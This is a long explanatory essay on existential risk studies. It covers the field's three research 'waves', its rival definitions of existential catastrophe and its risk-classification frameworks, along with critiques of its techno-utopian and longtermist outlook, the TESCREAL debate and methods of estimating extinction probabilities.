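# Existential risk studies: academic discipline or funder-shaped movement?

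## What existential risk studies is and how its three "waves" differ

Existential risk studies (ERS) is the research field that examines how humanity might go extinct or permanently lose its prospects. Researchers study nuclear war, engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence, climate change, asteroids and volcanoes, and look for what these dangers have in common. Three institutes are the best known. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and it closed in 2024. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, in 2011. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) opened at Cambridge in 2012.

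Some of the field's members think shared concepts and methods hold it together, while others point to a moral outlook and a few wealthy donors. Both can be true, because donors with firm views can fund a sound discipline. Nor does the absence of such donors guarantee that a field has common methods.

Global catastrophic risk, the wider of the field's two main terms, means a risk of serious harm on a global scale. Authors often set the threshold at the death of about 10% of humanity. Existential risk is the extreme case. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh explain in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* that an existential catastrophe differs mainly in that it curtails the possibility of recovery. A plague that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if the survivors died out or never rebuilt.

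A few moral ideas recur in the literature. Total utilitarians hold that the right act produces the greatest total well-being, including that of people who would not otherwise exist, so they consider extinction far worse than the deaths it causes. Transhumanists hold that humans should be free to use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Members of the effective altruism (EA) movement try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with given resources. Many are also longtermists, who treat improving the long-run future as a moral priority. Strong longtermists think that in some situations the best choice is simply the one with the best long-run effects.

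Expected value connects these ideas to policy. It is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives the best-known calculation. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 lives of normal length lie ahead. Lowering the chance of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, then saves 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives in expectation, or 100 million. The arithmetic is sound, but counting possible future people at full weight is controversial.

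### Three waves, four marks

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) is the most detailed history of the field, written by two of its members and covering the period up to 2020. It divides the field into three research paradigms, called waves, which differ in their definitions, motivating values, ways of classifying risks, and methods.

| | First wave (from 2002) | Second wave (after 2009) | Third wave (from about 2014) |
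|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Lost potential | Lost expected value | Looser, often global catastrophic risk |
| Values | Transhumanism, total utilitarianism | Effective altruism, longtermism | Several, with more weight on people alive now |
| Classification | By outcome and by cause | By where extra effort does most good | By weak points in global systems |
| Methods | Causal chains from trigger to disaster | Expected value, subjective probability | Systems analysis, tools from other fields |

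Long before the first wave, scientists had warned of particular dangers, as Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein did about the hydrogen bomb in 1955 and Carl Sagan did about nuclear winter in 1983. Beard and Torres date the unified field to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) because it treated all such dangers as one class. Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local, global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and called those that are both global and terminal "existential". His definition covers any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". It excludes a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, since humanity could eventually recover from either.

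The second half of that definition matters most. Bostrom sorted the outcomes the definition covers into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop into posthumans, beings far beyond present human limits. A "shriek" is a posthuman world that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, and a "whimper" is a posthuman civilisation that slowly loses whatever was worth having. In 2013 he reworked the scheme around "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Under both versions, a peaceful, comfortable society that permanently stopped inventing would count as an existential catastrophe, though few people outside the field would call it one. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) lists crafting precise definitions among the field's open challenges.

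Beard and Torres describe the first wave's method as "etiological", meaning that researchers pick a trigger, trace the steps from it to disaster, and look for a step to interrupt. Bostrom's 2002 list of bangs fits this description. He ranked it roughly by probability, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top and runaway global warming at the bottom.

The second wave came with effective altruism. Effective altruists took up the first wave's concern for the far future but had no prior commitment to transhumanism. They ranked causes by a rule, developed by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, that favours important, tractable and neglected problems, so a smaller danger can outrank a larger one. According to Beard and Torres, many longtermists put the control of superintelligent machines first, though they did not necessarily think such machines the most likely cause of catastrophe;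 they thought an extra researcher or dollar would achieve more there than in nuclear security or climate policy, where many people already worked.

This wave also produced the main rival to Bostrom's definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, began with a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. It is unclear whether this is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. If it counts and humanity later escapes, the loss was never permanent. If it doesn't count, the definition excludes the sort of event that people in the field want to prevent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose that a free future is worth V, life under the regime is worth almost nothing, and the chance of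 escape is 5%. When the regime takes power, expected value drops from about V to 0.05V, which is a catastrophe. If the chance of escape later vanishes, the remaining 0.05V is lost too, which is a second catastrophe. If people do escape, expected value rises back to V, and they call such a gain a "eucatastrophe", a word they took from Tolkien.

The disagreement over definitions seems shallow, judging by what the people who work on it say. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that the definitions agree on most cases, and they recommend plain "extinction risk" wherever that term is adequate. Greaves goes further in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and suggests, though without a conclusive argument, that the best reading of "potential" makes the two definitions equivalent in theory. Both definitions also leave open what counts as valuable, since Cotton-Barratt and Ord let "value" stand for whatever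 people care about, and Bostrom's "potential" needs a similar judgement about which futures are desirable. Two researchers could therefore accept the same definition and still disagree about which events fall under it.

According to Beard and Torres, the third wave grew as people from the earth sciences, disaster studies and public policy joined the field. They treat existential risk as something that emerges from complex systems, in which feedback loops can turn a small disturbance into a large one. They hold a range of ethical views, and many reject the aim of maximising future value. They also define their terms less exactly. Beard and Torres quote four definitions of global catastrophic risk from this literature, and only one contains a number.

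### One eruption, four frameworks

The treatment of large volcanic eruptions shows what the third wave changed. In 2002 Bostrom left supervolcanoes off his list of bangs because they seemed too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. He may well be right about extinction. Humanity may have survived one such eruption about 70,000 years ago, when the population may have fallen to between three and ten thousand, although Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh note that researchers still dispute the timing and the volcano's role. Third-wave authors are more interested in how an eruption would lead to famine and where people could intervene to prevent the famine.

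A CSER team supplied the most worked-out scheme. Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, split every scenario into three parts:

- **A critical system**, meaning one whose disturbance beyond some limit would sharply reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. They list candidates at seven levels, from basic physical conditions up to social and technical systems. Here it is the food supply.
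- **A global spread mechanism**, without which a failure stays regional. It may be a natural process, a human network such as air travel, or something that copies itself, such as a virus. Here winds carry fine particles around the world, and the particles block sunlight.
- **A failure to prevent or mitigate**, which may lie with individuals, with relations between people, with institutions or with the coordination among them. Nobody can stop a super-eruption, so the failure here is one of preparation: too little food that can be produced without sunlight.

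Applying the same analysis to several dangers can reveal remedies they share. Asteroid impacts and nuclear wars would also darken the sky and threaten harvests, so food production that does not depend on photosynthesis would help against all of them. A researcher who studied each hazard separately could easily miss this. Avin and colleagues caution that a remedy for several dangers does not automatically deserve priority, because probability, cost and effectiveness still matter, and their scheme does not provide any of these.

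Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, scholars of disaster law and policy at the University of Copenhagen, brought in three terms from disaster studies. The hazard is the harmful event, the vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do damage, and the exposure is the contact between the two. Beard and Torres apply them to this case: the eruption is the hazard, global crop failure the vulnerability, and reduced sunlight the exposure. The fit is a little loose, because crop failure is a result. The weakness behind it is the world's reliance on crops that need sunlight, with only small food reserves. The distinction matters because governments can build up reserves but cannot stop the eruption.

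Liu, Lauta and Maas concluded more broadly that a vulnerable civilisation could collapse after a shock that a sturdier one would absorb, an idea they summed up as "boring apocalypses". Volcano research at CSER has since taken a similar approach. One chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson 2024) maps active volcanoes against manufacturing and transport bottlenecks and finds that a fairly modest eruption near one of these bottlenecks could cause global harm. Bostrom's filter would have excluded such an eruption because it kept only hazards large enough to end human history by themselves.

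Baum and the Japan-based earth-system modeller Itsuki Handoh had earlier offered a way to think about how much loss is too much, in *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms* (2014). Planetary boundaries are limits on environmental change, such as disruption of the phosphorus cycle, beyond which the Earth may become a much less safe place for people. The paper combined this idea with catastrophic risk, which it defined as the risk of "crossing a large and damaging human system threshold". Baum (2018) describes a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of civilisation. A failed harvest that would mean a terrible year for a well-stocked world could therefore be a catastrophe for a poorly stocked one. Locating the threshold is difficult, though, and Beard and Torres concede that the framework remains underdeveloped and that researchers have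 applied it only informally.

Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, criticised her colleagues' choice of which risks to study. According to Beard and Torres, she divided risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. Sexy risks fit neatly within one discipline, strike suddenly and come from technology, which flatters human ingenuity. Unsexy risks cut across disciplines, build up slowly and come from ordinary behaviour. Her examples include soil erosion, freshwater scarcity and overpopulation, on which she also campaigns. The volcanic eruption fits within one discipline and is sudden, though it isn't technological. But the number of people who starve afterwards depends largely on unsexy factors, namely the state of soils, water and public finances in the years before.

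Kuhlemann's argument rests on an ethical claim that has nothing to do with systems. She holds that an existential catastrophe would be bad because of what it does to living people, not because of the value of the future it prevents. On that view, killing everyone is not much worse than killing a large share of people. The other three frameworks don't require this claim, and a strict longtermist could use Avin's scheme without changing any values.

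Researchers have begun to use these tools together. Beard, Holt and colleagues combined planetary boundaries with the field's classification schemes to study how climate change might contribute to a global catastrophe. Disciplines develop by building on earlier work in this way, but Avin, one of the co-authors, had helped create some of the tools, so the team was partly testing its own work.

### How CSER and GCRI describe the field

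CSER presents the field as a science in the making. In the *Afterword* to *The Era of Global Risk*, Beard (2023) describes a programme called "Science of Global Risk" that aims to develop a systematic way to identify, understand and manage extreme risks. Its members prefer to speak of "risk" in the singular, with many drivers, because a list of separate risks hides the links among them. The book's contributors include volcanologists, lawyers, economists and NASA's Planetary Defense Officer. The later *Anthology* adds some of the tools of a working science, such as a semi-automated system for reviewing literature, a dataset on the lifespans of political states and structured methods for spotting emerging threats.

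Its editors, Beard and Hobson, write that the field still gives an arguably disproportionate share of attention to hazards from technologies that many of its members want to see developed, and that much research still follows ethical and statistical commitments that have no direct connection to existential risk. In their introduction to a set of papers that grew largely out of a CSER conference, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it might be difficult to set strict limits on what the field covers.

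Baum has argued for building the field around global catastrophic risk, for reasons drawn more from risk analysis than from philosophy. Baum and Barrett proposed an "integrated assessment" that would study all the major risks together, because one catastrophe can set off another and a remedy for one risk can worsen a different one. For example, a war could interrupt a programme of cooling the planet, causing temperatures to jump. Nuclear explosives might deflect an asteroid, but keeping them ready for that purpose might make war more likely. Baum has also urged his colleagues to start from the concerns of decision-makers, few of whom are moved by theories about the far future.

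In a question-and-answer session for effective altruists, Baum (2015) acknowledged that people were often confused by GCRI's use of "global catastrophic risk". He explained that the institute concentrates on catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm, which is close to what others call existential risk and quite different from the 10% threshold.

The two institutes have lately moved in different directions. At GCRI, Baum (2026) has turned to political science, with a series of articles since April 2025 on democracy and catastrophic risk, a symposium on world peace in March 2026 and a report on militaries, written with four colleagues, in August 2026. The series began with his alarm at American politics and led him to think that experts in his own profession weaken democracy when they give neutral advice directly to officials, because this cuts ordinary citizens out of policy. CSER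 has stayed closer to systems research. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) has twelve authors, of whom nine work at CSER and a tenth, Anders Sandberg, came from FHI. GCRI and CSER also overlap in personnel, since Baum sits on CSER's advisory board.

### How well the history holds up

Beard and Torres acknowledge that they are interested parties. They place themselves "squarely" in the third wave, which their account presents most favorably. They also say that the waves are not cohesive schools, that scholars have moved between them without changing their minds much, and that no wave replaced the one before.

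The dates and names support these cautions. Baum and Handoh published their third-wave framework in 2014, a year before the expected-value definition that represents the second wave. The account of the third wave also includes Cotton-Barratt, Sandberg and Bostrom, who is there for a later classification of civilisation's vulnerabilities. The first wave's label, "etiological", describes half of the scheme in Bostrom's 2002 paper, which sorts risks first by outcome and then by cause within each outcome. The boundaries between the waves have also shifted. In their chapter, Beard and Torres describe Bayesian reasoning, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, as becoming prominent in the second wave, but in the 2023 afterword Beard counts it among the first wave's shared assumptions. Beard adds there that others tell the history differently.

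So the waves are better understood as positions than as successive periods. Beard and Torres call the two leading positions today, EA longtermism and systems analysis, "in many ways incompatible", but think both offer valuable insights. Both claims can be true because the positions differ more in their priorities than on the facts. For example, one project might slightly lower the chance of extinction, while another would prevent a famine severe enough to kill a tenth of humanity, after which the survivors would recover. A longtermist and a follower of Kuhlemann could accept the same model of both dangers and still fund different projects.

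Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas who worked with FHI, traces a much longer history in his book *X-Risk* (2020), which his interviewers outline in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*. For most of Western history, he argues, thinkers assumed that value could not be destroyed. On this view, anything valuable that vanished here would exist elsewhere or return. Aristotle believed that the arts and sciences had been lost and found again infinitely often, and as late as the eighteenth century Kant would have bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets was inhabited. Religious apocalypse was compatible with this view, since it was a judgement with a meaning and usually an afterlife. Extinction became thinkable only after naturalists accepted that fossils were the remains of vanished species and mathematicians found ways to reason about events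 that had never happened. By 1874 the philosopher Henry Sidgwick could describe human extinction as the greatest conceivable crime from a utilitarian point of view.

Beard and Torres draw on Moynihan for their own prehistory, but they use history to show how particular commitments steered research. Moynihan set out to show a case of clear intellectual progress, against colleagues who use history to discredit present-day beliefs. Each account suits the institute its author came from. Moynihan's does show that the idea of extinction is far older than any of the field's donors. The founding definition also predates them, since Bostrom published it while working at Yale, three years before FHI existed and well before effective altruism became a movement. But the idea's age doesn't explain how it became a research field, and neither history settles why dozens of people kept working on it after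 2005.

Whether the field is a discipline depends on how far its members agree on Beard and Torres's four marks, or at least on how to argue about them. Whether its funders shaped it depends on whether its results would change under different funders. A model of how an eruption causes a harvest to fail should give the same results whoever pays for it, but a ranking of causes by the value of the far future may change, because a donor who doesn't share that valuation has no reason to accept the ranking.

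## The charge that one moral outlook dominates the field, and the replies

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who wrote as insiders at FHI and CSER respectively, argue that one such valuation already dominates the field. They call it the "techno-utopian approach" (TUA), a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. These beliefs reinforce one another because a future full of happy posthumans would contain so much well-being that protecting it would outweigh almost anything people could do for one another today. Bostrom has estimated that descendants who turned the nearby galaxies into computers could run about 10^38 conscious simulations per century.

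Critics argue that one moral outlook dominates the field, that few people outside the field share it, and that the field's definitions assume it. They add that acting on this outlook could make a catastrophe more likely. They conclude that researchers should separate ethics from risk analysis and that citizens should judge the resulting policies.

### How dominant the outlook is, and how rare

The evidence for dominance is mostly bibliographic. In May 2021 Google Scholar listed 1,046 citations for Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 combined, and 24 for the 2018 paper by Liu, Lauta and Maas. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because Bostrom's papers had been out for about 19 and 8 years and the other for only three. Bostrom's papers averaged roughly 39 citations per paper per year and the other paper 8, a fivefold difference instead of a fortyfold one. Scholars also cite work they reject,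 as Cremer and Kemp do here. The popular books are better evidence. Cremer and Kemp find much of the outlook in *Superintelligence*, *The Precipice*, *Life 3.0* and *What We Owe the Future*, which introduced the subject to most of its readers.

Some reviewers told Cremer and Kemp that there is no TUA, or that it doesn't dominate if it exists. One reader who had worked on existential risk for five or six years was surprised to see it described as the standard approach, having never felt drawn to transhumanism or strong longtermism. Cremer and Kemp anticipate this objection in the paper by calling the TUA an "ideal type", like capitalism, which people can recognise in countries that differ in many details. That is a fair way to describe a cluster of ideas, but it leaves unclear how many of the three beliefs a researcher must hold to count. Their case is good for the field's founding texts and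 best-known books. It is weaker for the field's researchers, because Cremer and Kemp did not survey them and many third-wave authors plainly don't fit the type.

To show that the outlook is rare, Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. Only some consequentialists are utilitarians, and fewer still are total utilitarians. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, of whom 90% were male, with a median age of 30 to 33. That survey covers only people who joined a transhumanist group, so it doesn't measure how many others would accept some transhumanist ideas, and Cremer and Kemp say that nobody knows. Philosophers don't agree on any moral theory, so a field built on any single rival theory would also be unrepresentative.

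There is little evidence about the general public's views. Cremer and Kemp mention two studies. One found support for adding future people in some contexts but not in others. In the other, lay people's intuitions overlapped with the field's arguments, but the result depended heavily on how the researchers framed the questions.

Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unusual view may be correct, but they object to relying on one such view when its holders influence policy. A report by the UN Secretary-General had already mentioned existential risks, and Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, had referred to the philosopher Toby Ord. Other moral theories also give reasons to prevent extinction, such as the suffering it would cause or duties between generations. But in Cremer and Kemp's view, these reasons don't establish that most of what matters lies in the far future.

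### Making humanity safe before deciding what for

Ord's definition of existential risk looks more neutral than Bostrom's. In *The Precipice* (2020) he defines it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and he leaves open what that potential is. Ord argues that humanity should first reduce existential risk to a minimum, which he calls "existential security". It could then begin a "Long Reflection", a patient, collective discussion of what its potential consists of.

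Cremer and Kemp think this puts the steps in an impossible order. To reach existential security, people have to know which risks threaten humanity's potential, which requires some idea of what that potential is. Ord postpones that question until the risks are already low.

Whether a permanent halt to new technology would be an existential catastrophe depends on one's moral outlook. A transhumanist would see it as the loss of nearly everything worth having, while someone who cares most about equality or virtue might see no great loss. Governments should guard against a halt now if it would be an existential catastrophe, but halting some technologies may be a good route to safety if it wouldn't. They have to choose between these policies before any Long Reflection takes place.

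Ord could take an answer from the paper itself. Almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike would remove many futures that people might plausibly want, so humanity could start with these dangers and argue about the rest later. This answer works well for extinction, which many kinds of moral theory condemn, and the agreement may extend further. The paper says it is unclear why people who value virtue, freedom or equality should find a future without industry abhorrent. A commenter on Cremer and Kemp's announcement of the paper replied that such a future would have a child and infant mortality rate of 48.6%, which few moral outlooks would treat with indifference. But moral outlooks do not all condemn a healthy, comfortable society that has stopped inventing.

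Longtermists also reply that the aim is to avoid "lock-in", meaning decisions that later generations can't reverse. When Bostrom and Ord warn against keeping human nature as it is, they mean keeping it that way permanently, and a person who dislikes transhumanism could still want to leave the choice to posterity. This is a fair reading of Bostrom and Ord, but a policy of keeping options open still requires a judgement about which ones matter. Cremer and Kemp point out that nobody wants to keep every option open, since some are dystopias. Options also conflict, because developing a dangerous technology preserves the futures that depend on it and endangers all the others.

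They see one advantage in Bostrom's definition: he makes his commitment to technological maturity explicit, so readers can notice and reject it. A definition that refers only to "potential" or "value" may include the same commitment without readers noticing. They think Ord's does, because the last chapter of *The Precipice* discusses transhumanism and the settlement of space admiringly and at length.

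### Whether the outlook could raise the risk

Cremer and Kemp also argue that the outlook adds to the danger, partly through technological determinism, the belief that people can do little to change the course of technology. Bostrom has conjectured that unless development stops altogether, humanity will eventually acquire every important basic capability. Others argue that military and economic competition forces states to build whatever gives them an advantage. If they are right, bans will fail, and the best remaining strategy is "differential technological development", speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that they arrive in a safer order.

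Cremer and Kemp ask why finely adjusting many linked technologies worldwide should be easier than a ban. States have given up a weapon before. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention against hostile uses of weather modification seems to have curtailed further research. Cremer and Kemp also find it inconsistent that researchers in the field often support stopping risky experiments on pathogens, while *The Precipice* recommends research into safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities in all areas, over delaying or halting AGI. They suspect the difference reflects what people want, since AI is central to the techno-utopian future and pathogen experiments are not.

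A commenter called Rubi complained that the paper never gives the case for differential development. The case is that longtermists can't stop technology on their own, and could lose the chance to steer it if they campaigned for a general halt. Safer laboratories and early detection of new pathogens, by contrast, help even if no other country cooperates. Rubi also thought that the paper covers too much and often backs a criticism with one or two citations instead of arguing for it. Cremer and Kemp replied that they took no position on differential development and objected only that so little peer-reviewed work supports it. They asked readers to treat the paper much like a research agenda. That is more modest than the abstract, which says that the TUA "advocates for dangerous mitigation strategies". Rubi's complaint is fair on this point, but it leaves the question about bans unanswered.

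The claim that people in and around the field won't consider stopping a technology has also become harder to defend. Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whose writing on machine superintelligence has influenced the field, wants an indefinite pause in AI research. Yudkowsky supports an international treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that break it, even nuclear powers. His position is a counterexample to the charge of determinism, but it is also an example of the extreme measures that Cremer and Kemp worry about.

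They worry that fear of extinction could justify nearly any emergency power. Their main example is the nuclear bomb. In the United States, the prospect of sudden war led to a system in which the president alone can order a nuclear attack, and to new levels of secrecy that did little to stop other countries from getting the weapon. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where executives used more emergency provisions, after controlling for the severity and size of the disaster. This correlation doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths, but it doesn't support the idea that they save lives.

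Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the critics' main example from within the field. He imagined inventions that destroy civilisation by default, such as a weapon of mass destruction that anyone could make at home. To guard against them, he considered preventive policing, stronger global governance and surveillance of everyone. Each person might wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and "freedom officers" could send drones or police when they saw something suspicious.

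Readers can take Bostrom's surveillance proposal as a thought experiment, and some who liked the rest of Cremer and Kemp's paper said that scholars should be free to examine the reasons for a measure they would reject overall. Cremer and Kemp reply that Bostrom published the article in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and promoted the idea in a TED talk. He writes in the box that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before the invention. The proposal is conditional, but a government could never be sure that the condition was false, so it could always find a reason to start. Cremer and Kemp add that the states, armies and large technology firms that would run the surveillance are also the main producers of the hazards.

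Bostrom's definition makes the dilemma worse because it counts a permanent end to technological progress as an existential catastrophe. A society facing dangerous inventions can then only keep developing technology under surveillance or stop and suffer that catastrophe. Someone who doesn't accept the definition could also stop the dangerous inventions and continue with the others.

### Separating the ethics and asking the public

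Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four parts. "Extinction ethics" would ask how bad human extinction is, and "existential ethics" would compare possible future societies. The other two parts, which are suited to scientific analysis, would study what causes global catastrophes and what causes extinction. The division looks workable because parts of the field already follow it. For example, Avin's classification does not depend on any view about the value of the far future. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always involve some values and ask researchers to state them.

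They also want the field to recruit people with different values, backgrounds and disciplines, and to put its policy proposals before assemblies of ordinary citizens. They give three reasons: everyone has a stake in humanity's future, diverse groups judge better, and voters restrain extreme measures.

The claim about judgement rests on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. As Cremer and Kemp report it, a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a less diverse group whose members are individually better. The political theorist Hélène Landemore built on this to argue that inclusive democracies should, on average, choose better than a wise few. The theorem is disputed, and even if it holds, it supports only part of Cremer and Kemp's case, because it assumes that the problem-solvers all agree on what counts as a better solution. It might therefore help with a question such as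 how many people would starve after an eruption, but it is little help in deciding whether a society without progress is a catastrophe, since people disagree there about what "better" means. The argument that people who bear a risk should have a say in it doesn't depend on the theorem, and is the sounder basis for citizens' assemblies.

The evidence that voters act as a restraint is more concrete. Cremer and Kemp cite research showing that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and surveys that find little public support for using nuclear weapons. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching measures. Cremer and Kemp attribute much of this to self-interest, since voters won't tolerate a catastrophe that might kill them.

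Rubi's other objection concerns future generations. They can't vote or sit in an assembly, and voters' self-interest doesn't protect people who will be born in 300 years. Longtermists regard this problem as the main reason for their work. This problem shows that majority voting isn't enough, but it doesn't show that experts should decide, because future people didn't choose the experts either. An assembly could hear arguments on behalf of future people, as the climate assemblies in effect did. Existing evidence doesn't settle whether its members would give those arguments enough weight.

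### From Torres's essays to TESCREAL

Émile Torres, a former longtermist who co-wrote the history of the three waves, has made harsher charges. In two 2021 essays, in *Aeon* and *Current Affairs*, Torres argued that longtermists use humanity's "potential" to mean transhumanism, the settlement of space and something close to total utilitarianism. Torres warned that people who believe nothing matters more than this potential may neglect climate change and poverty or even justify terrible acts.

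Longtermists replied that their view is simpler than this, holding that future people matter, that there may be very many of them, and that people today can affect how their lives go, so improving the long-run future is one key priority among others. People can hold this view without accepting utilitarianism or favouring life in space, and some longtermists call transhumanism a fringe view in their circles. They also complained that Torres quoted Bostrom selectively. Torres quoted him as saying that priorities one to four should be to reduce existential risk, but the sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", and Bostrom isn't one. Torres also quoted his description of a recoverable collapse as "a small misstep for mankind" but left out the next sentence, where he suggests that people should perhaps regard both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad.

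These corrections matter for any judgement of Bostrom, but they do less to answer the worry that longtermism could justify terrible acts. Longtermists point to their caution about extreme reasoning, their uncertainty about ethics and their published advice against doing harm for good ends. But these restraints are added to the view, and someone who held it without them would have few reasons not to commit such acts. Longtermists answer that autocrats can abuse any ideology, and Cremer and Kemp make a similar comparison with Marx, who never intended communism to justify Stalin.

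Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru then made a broader attack in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and create posthuman minds, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. "Rationalism" here means the community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres say these ideologies have common roots, overlapping membership, a belief in both utopia and apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and great influence among technology billionaires.

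They also claim that the bundle descends from eugenics. The first wave of eugenicists, who followed Francis Galton, tried to control who had children. The second appeared in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to "improve" people within one generation. Transhumanism is the link, since twentieth-century eugenicists developed it. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was a leading figure in the British Eugenics Society. The descent is well documented for transhumanism, but the claim fits effective altruism much less well, since Giving What We Can, one of that movement's first organisations, still dealt only with global poverty in 2010. An idea's origin also does not show that it is wrong, and longtermists note that modern medicine has cruel experiments in its past too.

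Gebru and Torres also claim that this tradition motivates much of the push to build AGI and that, as a result, racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement behind it. They cite statements by prominent figures, the community's preoccupation with IQ, and a record of shared members and donors. They accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these beliefs. Their evidence can show that some influential people hold these ideas. To show that the ideas drive the race to build AGI, they would have to give reasons to think that companies would have behaved differently without them, because profit and rivalry would also push companies to build it. The philosopher Seth Lazar has called the account highly polemical and said that it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is in the eye of the beholder.

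Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, concedes part of the case. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it costs lives, yet both assume that AI will shape the future and that intelligent descendants of humanity should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but share assumptions that would stand out to a medieval peasant. The label can help outsiders notice these assumptions. It doesn't identify a single ideology, because many people accept one of the beliefs it groups together and reject others. A doctrine that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share also can't explain why they disagree about AI research.

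Brennan overreaches in saying that the real dispute with Torres is about facts and hardly involves philosophy. On this account, people who expect AI to kill everyone within 30 years worry about AI, and those who don't expect this worry about climate change instead. Yet Brennan also says that a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction from climate change would give most people a reason to do slightly more about it, and a longtermist a reason to consider banning aeroplanes. The facts are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from values.

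Later critics of the AI industry have used the argument in different ways. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adopts the TESCREAL account and adds that the humanity these movements promise to save does not include Black and marginalised people. It relies on Gebru and Torres for the history, so it is not independent evidence for that history. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes longtermist ethics as a way to justify sacrifices today for a supposedly greater future, with Andreessen as one example. He is a poor example, because he wants AI to prevent deaths that happen now, from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) is more careful. It notes that longtermism can motivate criticism of the technology industry by raising concern about existential risk, or reinforce the industry's ambitions by making AGI seem necessary for humanity's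 long-term future.

Gebru and Torres wrote about the people who build and fund AGI. Their argument applies to existential risk studies only where the field shares members, ideas or donors with those people. It has little bearing on a CSER researcher who maps volcanoes near shipping routes, but more on an institute whose budget depends on a technology billionaire.

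## How the field estimates risk, and whether the numbers can be trusted

People who disagree about how bad extinction would be could still agree on how likely it is, but they have little evidence to go on. Humanity has never gone extinct, so researchers can't calculate the risk from past cases, as insurers do for house fires. They reason instead from smaller disasters, models or opinion. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood…*, collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and examined the methods behind them.

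### Putting a number on something unprecedented

Humanity's survival so far gives some evidence about the risk from natural hazards. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. If nature had a 1 in 14,000 chance of killing everyone in any given year, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million, or (1 − 1/14,000)^200,000. The true annual risk is therefore almost certainly lower. Cremer and Kemp point out that this bound assumes people today are as vulnerable as people in the Palaeolithic. The estimate also faces a logical problem called the "anthropic shadow". Only survivors can look back at the record, so they would find no human extinction in it however high the risk had been.

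Short records mislead too. If asteroids of a given size strike with probability 0.004 per year, there is a 67% chance that none will strike in a given century, and a researcher who counted only strikes would then underestimate the risk. Gordon Woo, a catastrophe modeler, recommends counting near misses as well.

Where history has no examples, researchers can break an event into steps and multiply the probabilities. For a pandemic that starts in a laboratory, they estimate the chance that a worker catches the virus and the chance that it then gets past the safeguards. When two groups of researchers applied this model to the same influenza research, their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. More elaborate models, such as fault trees and Bayesian networks, map how several failures could combine, but someone still has to supply the inputs.

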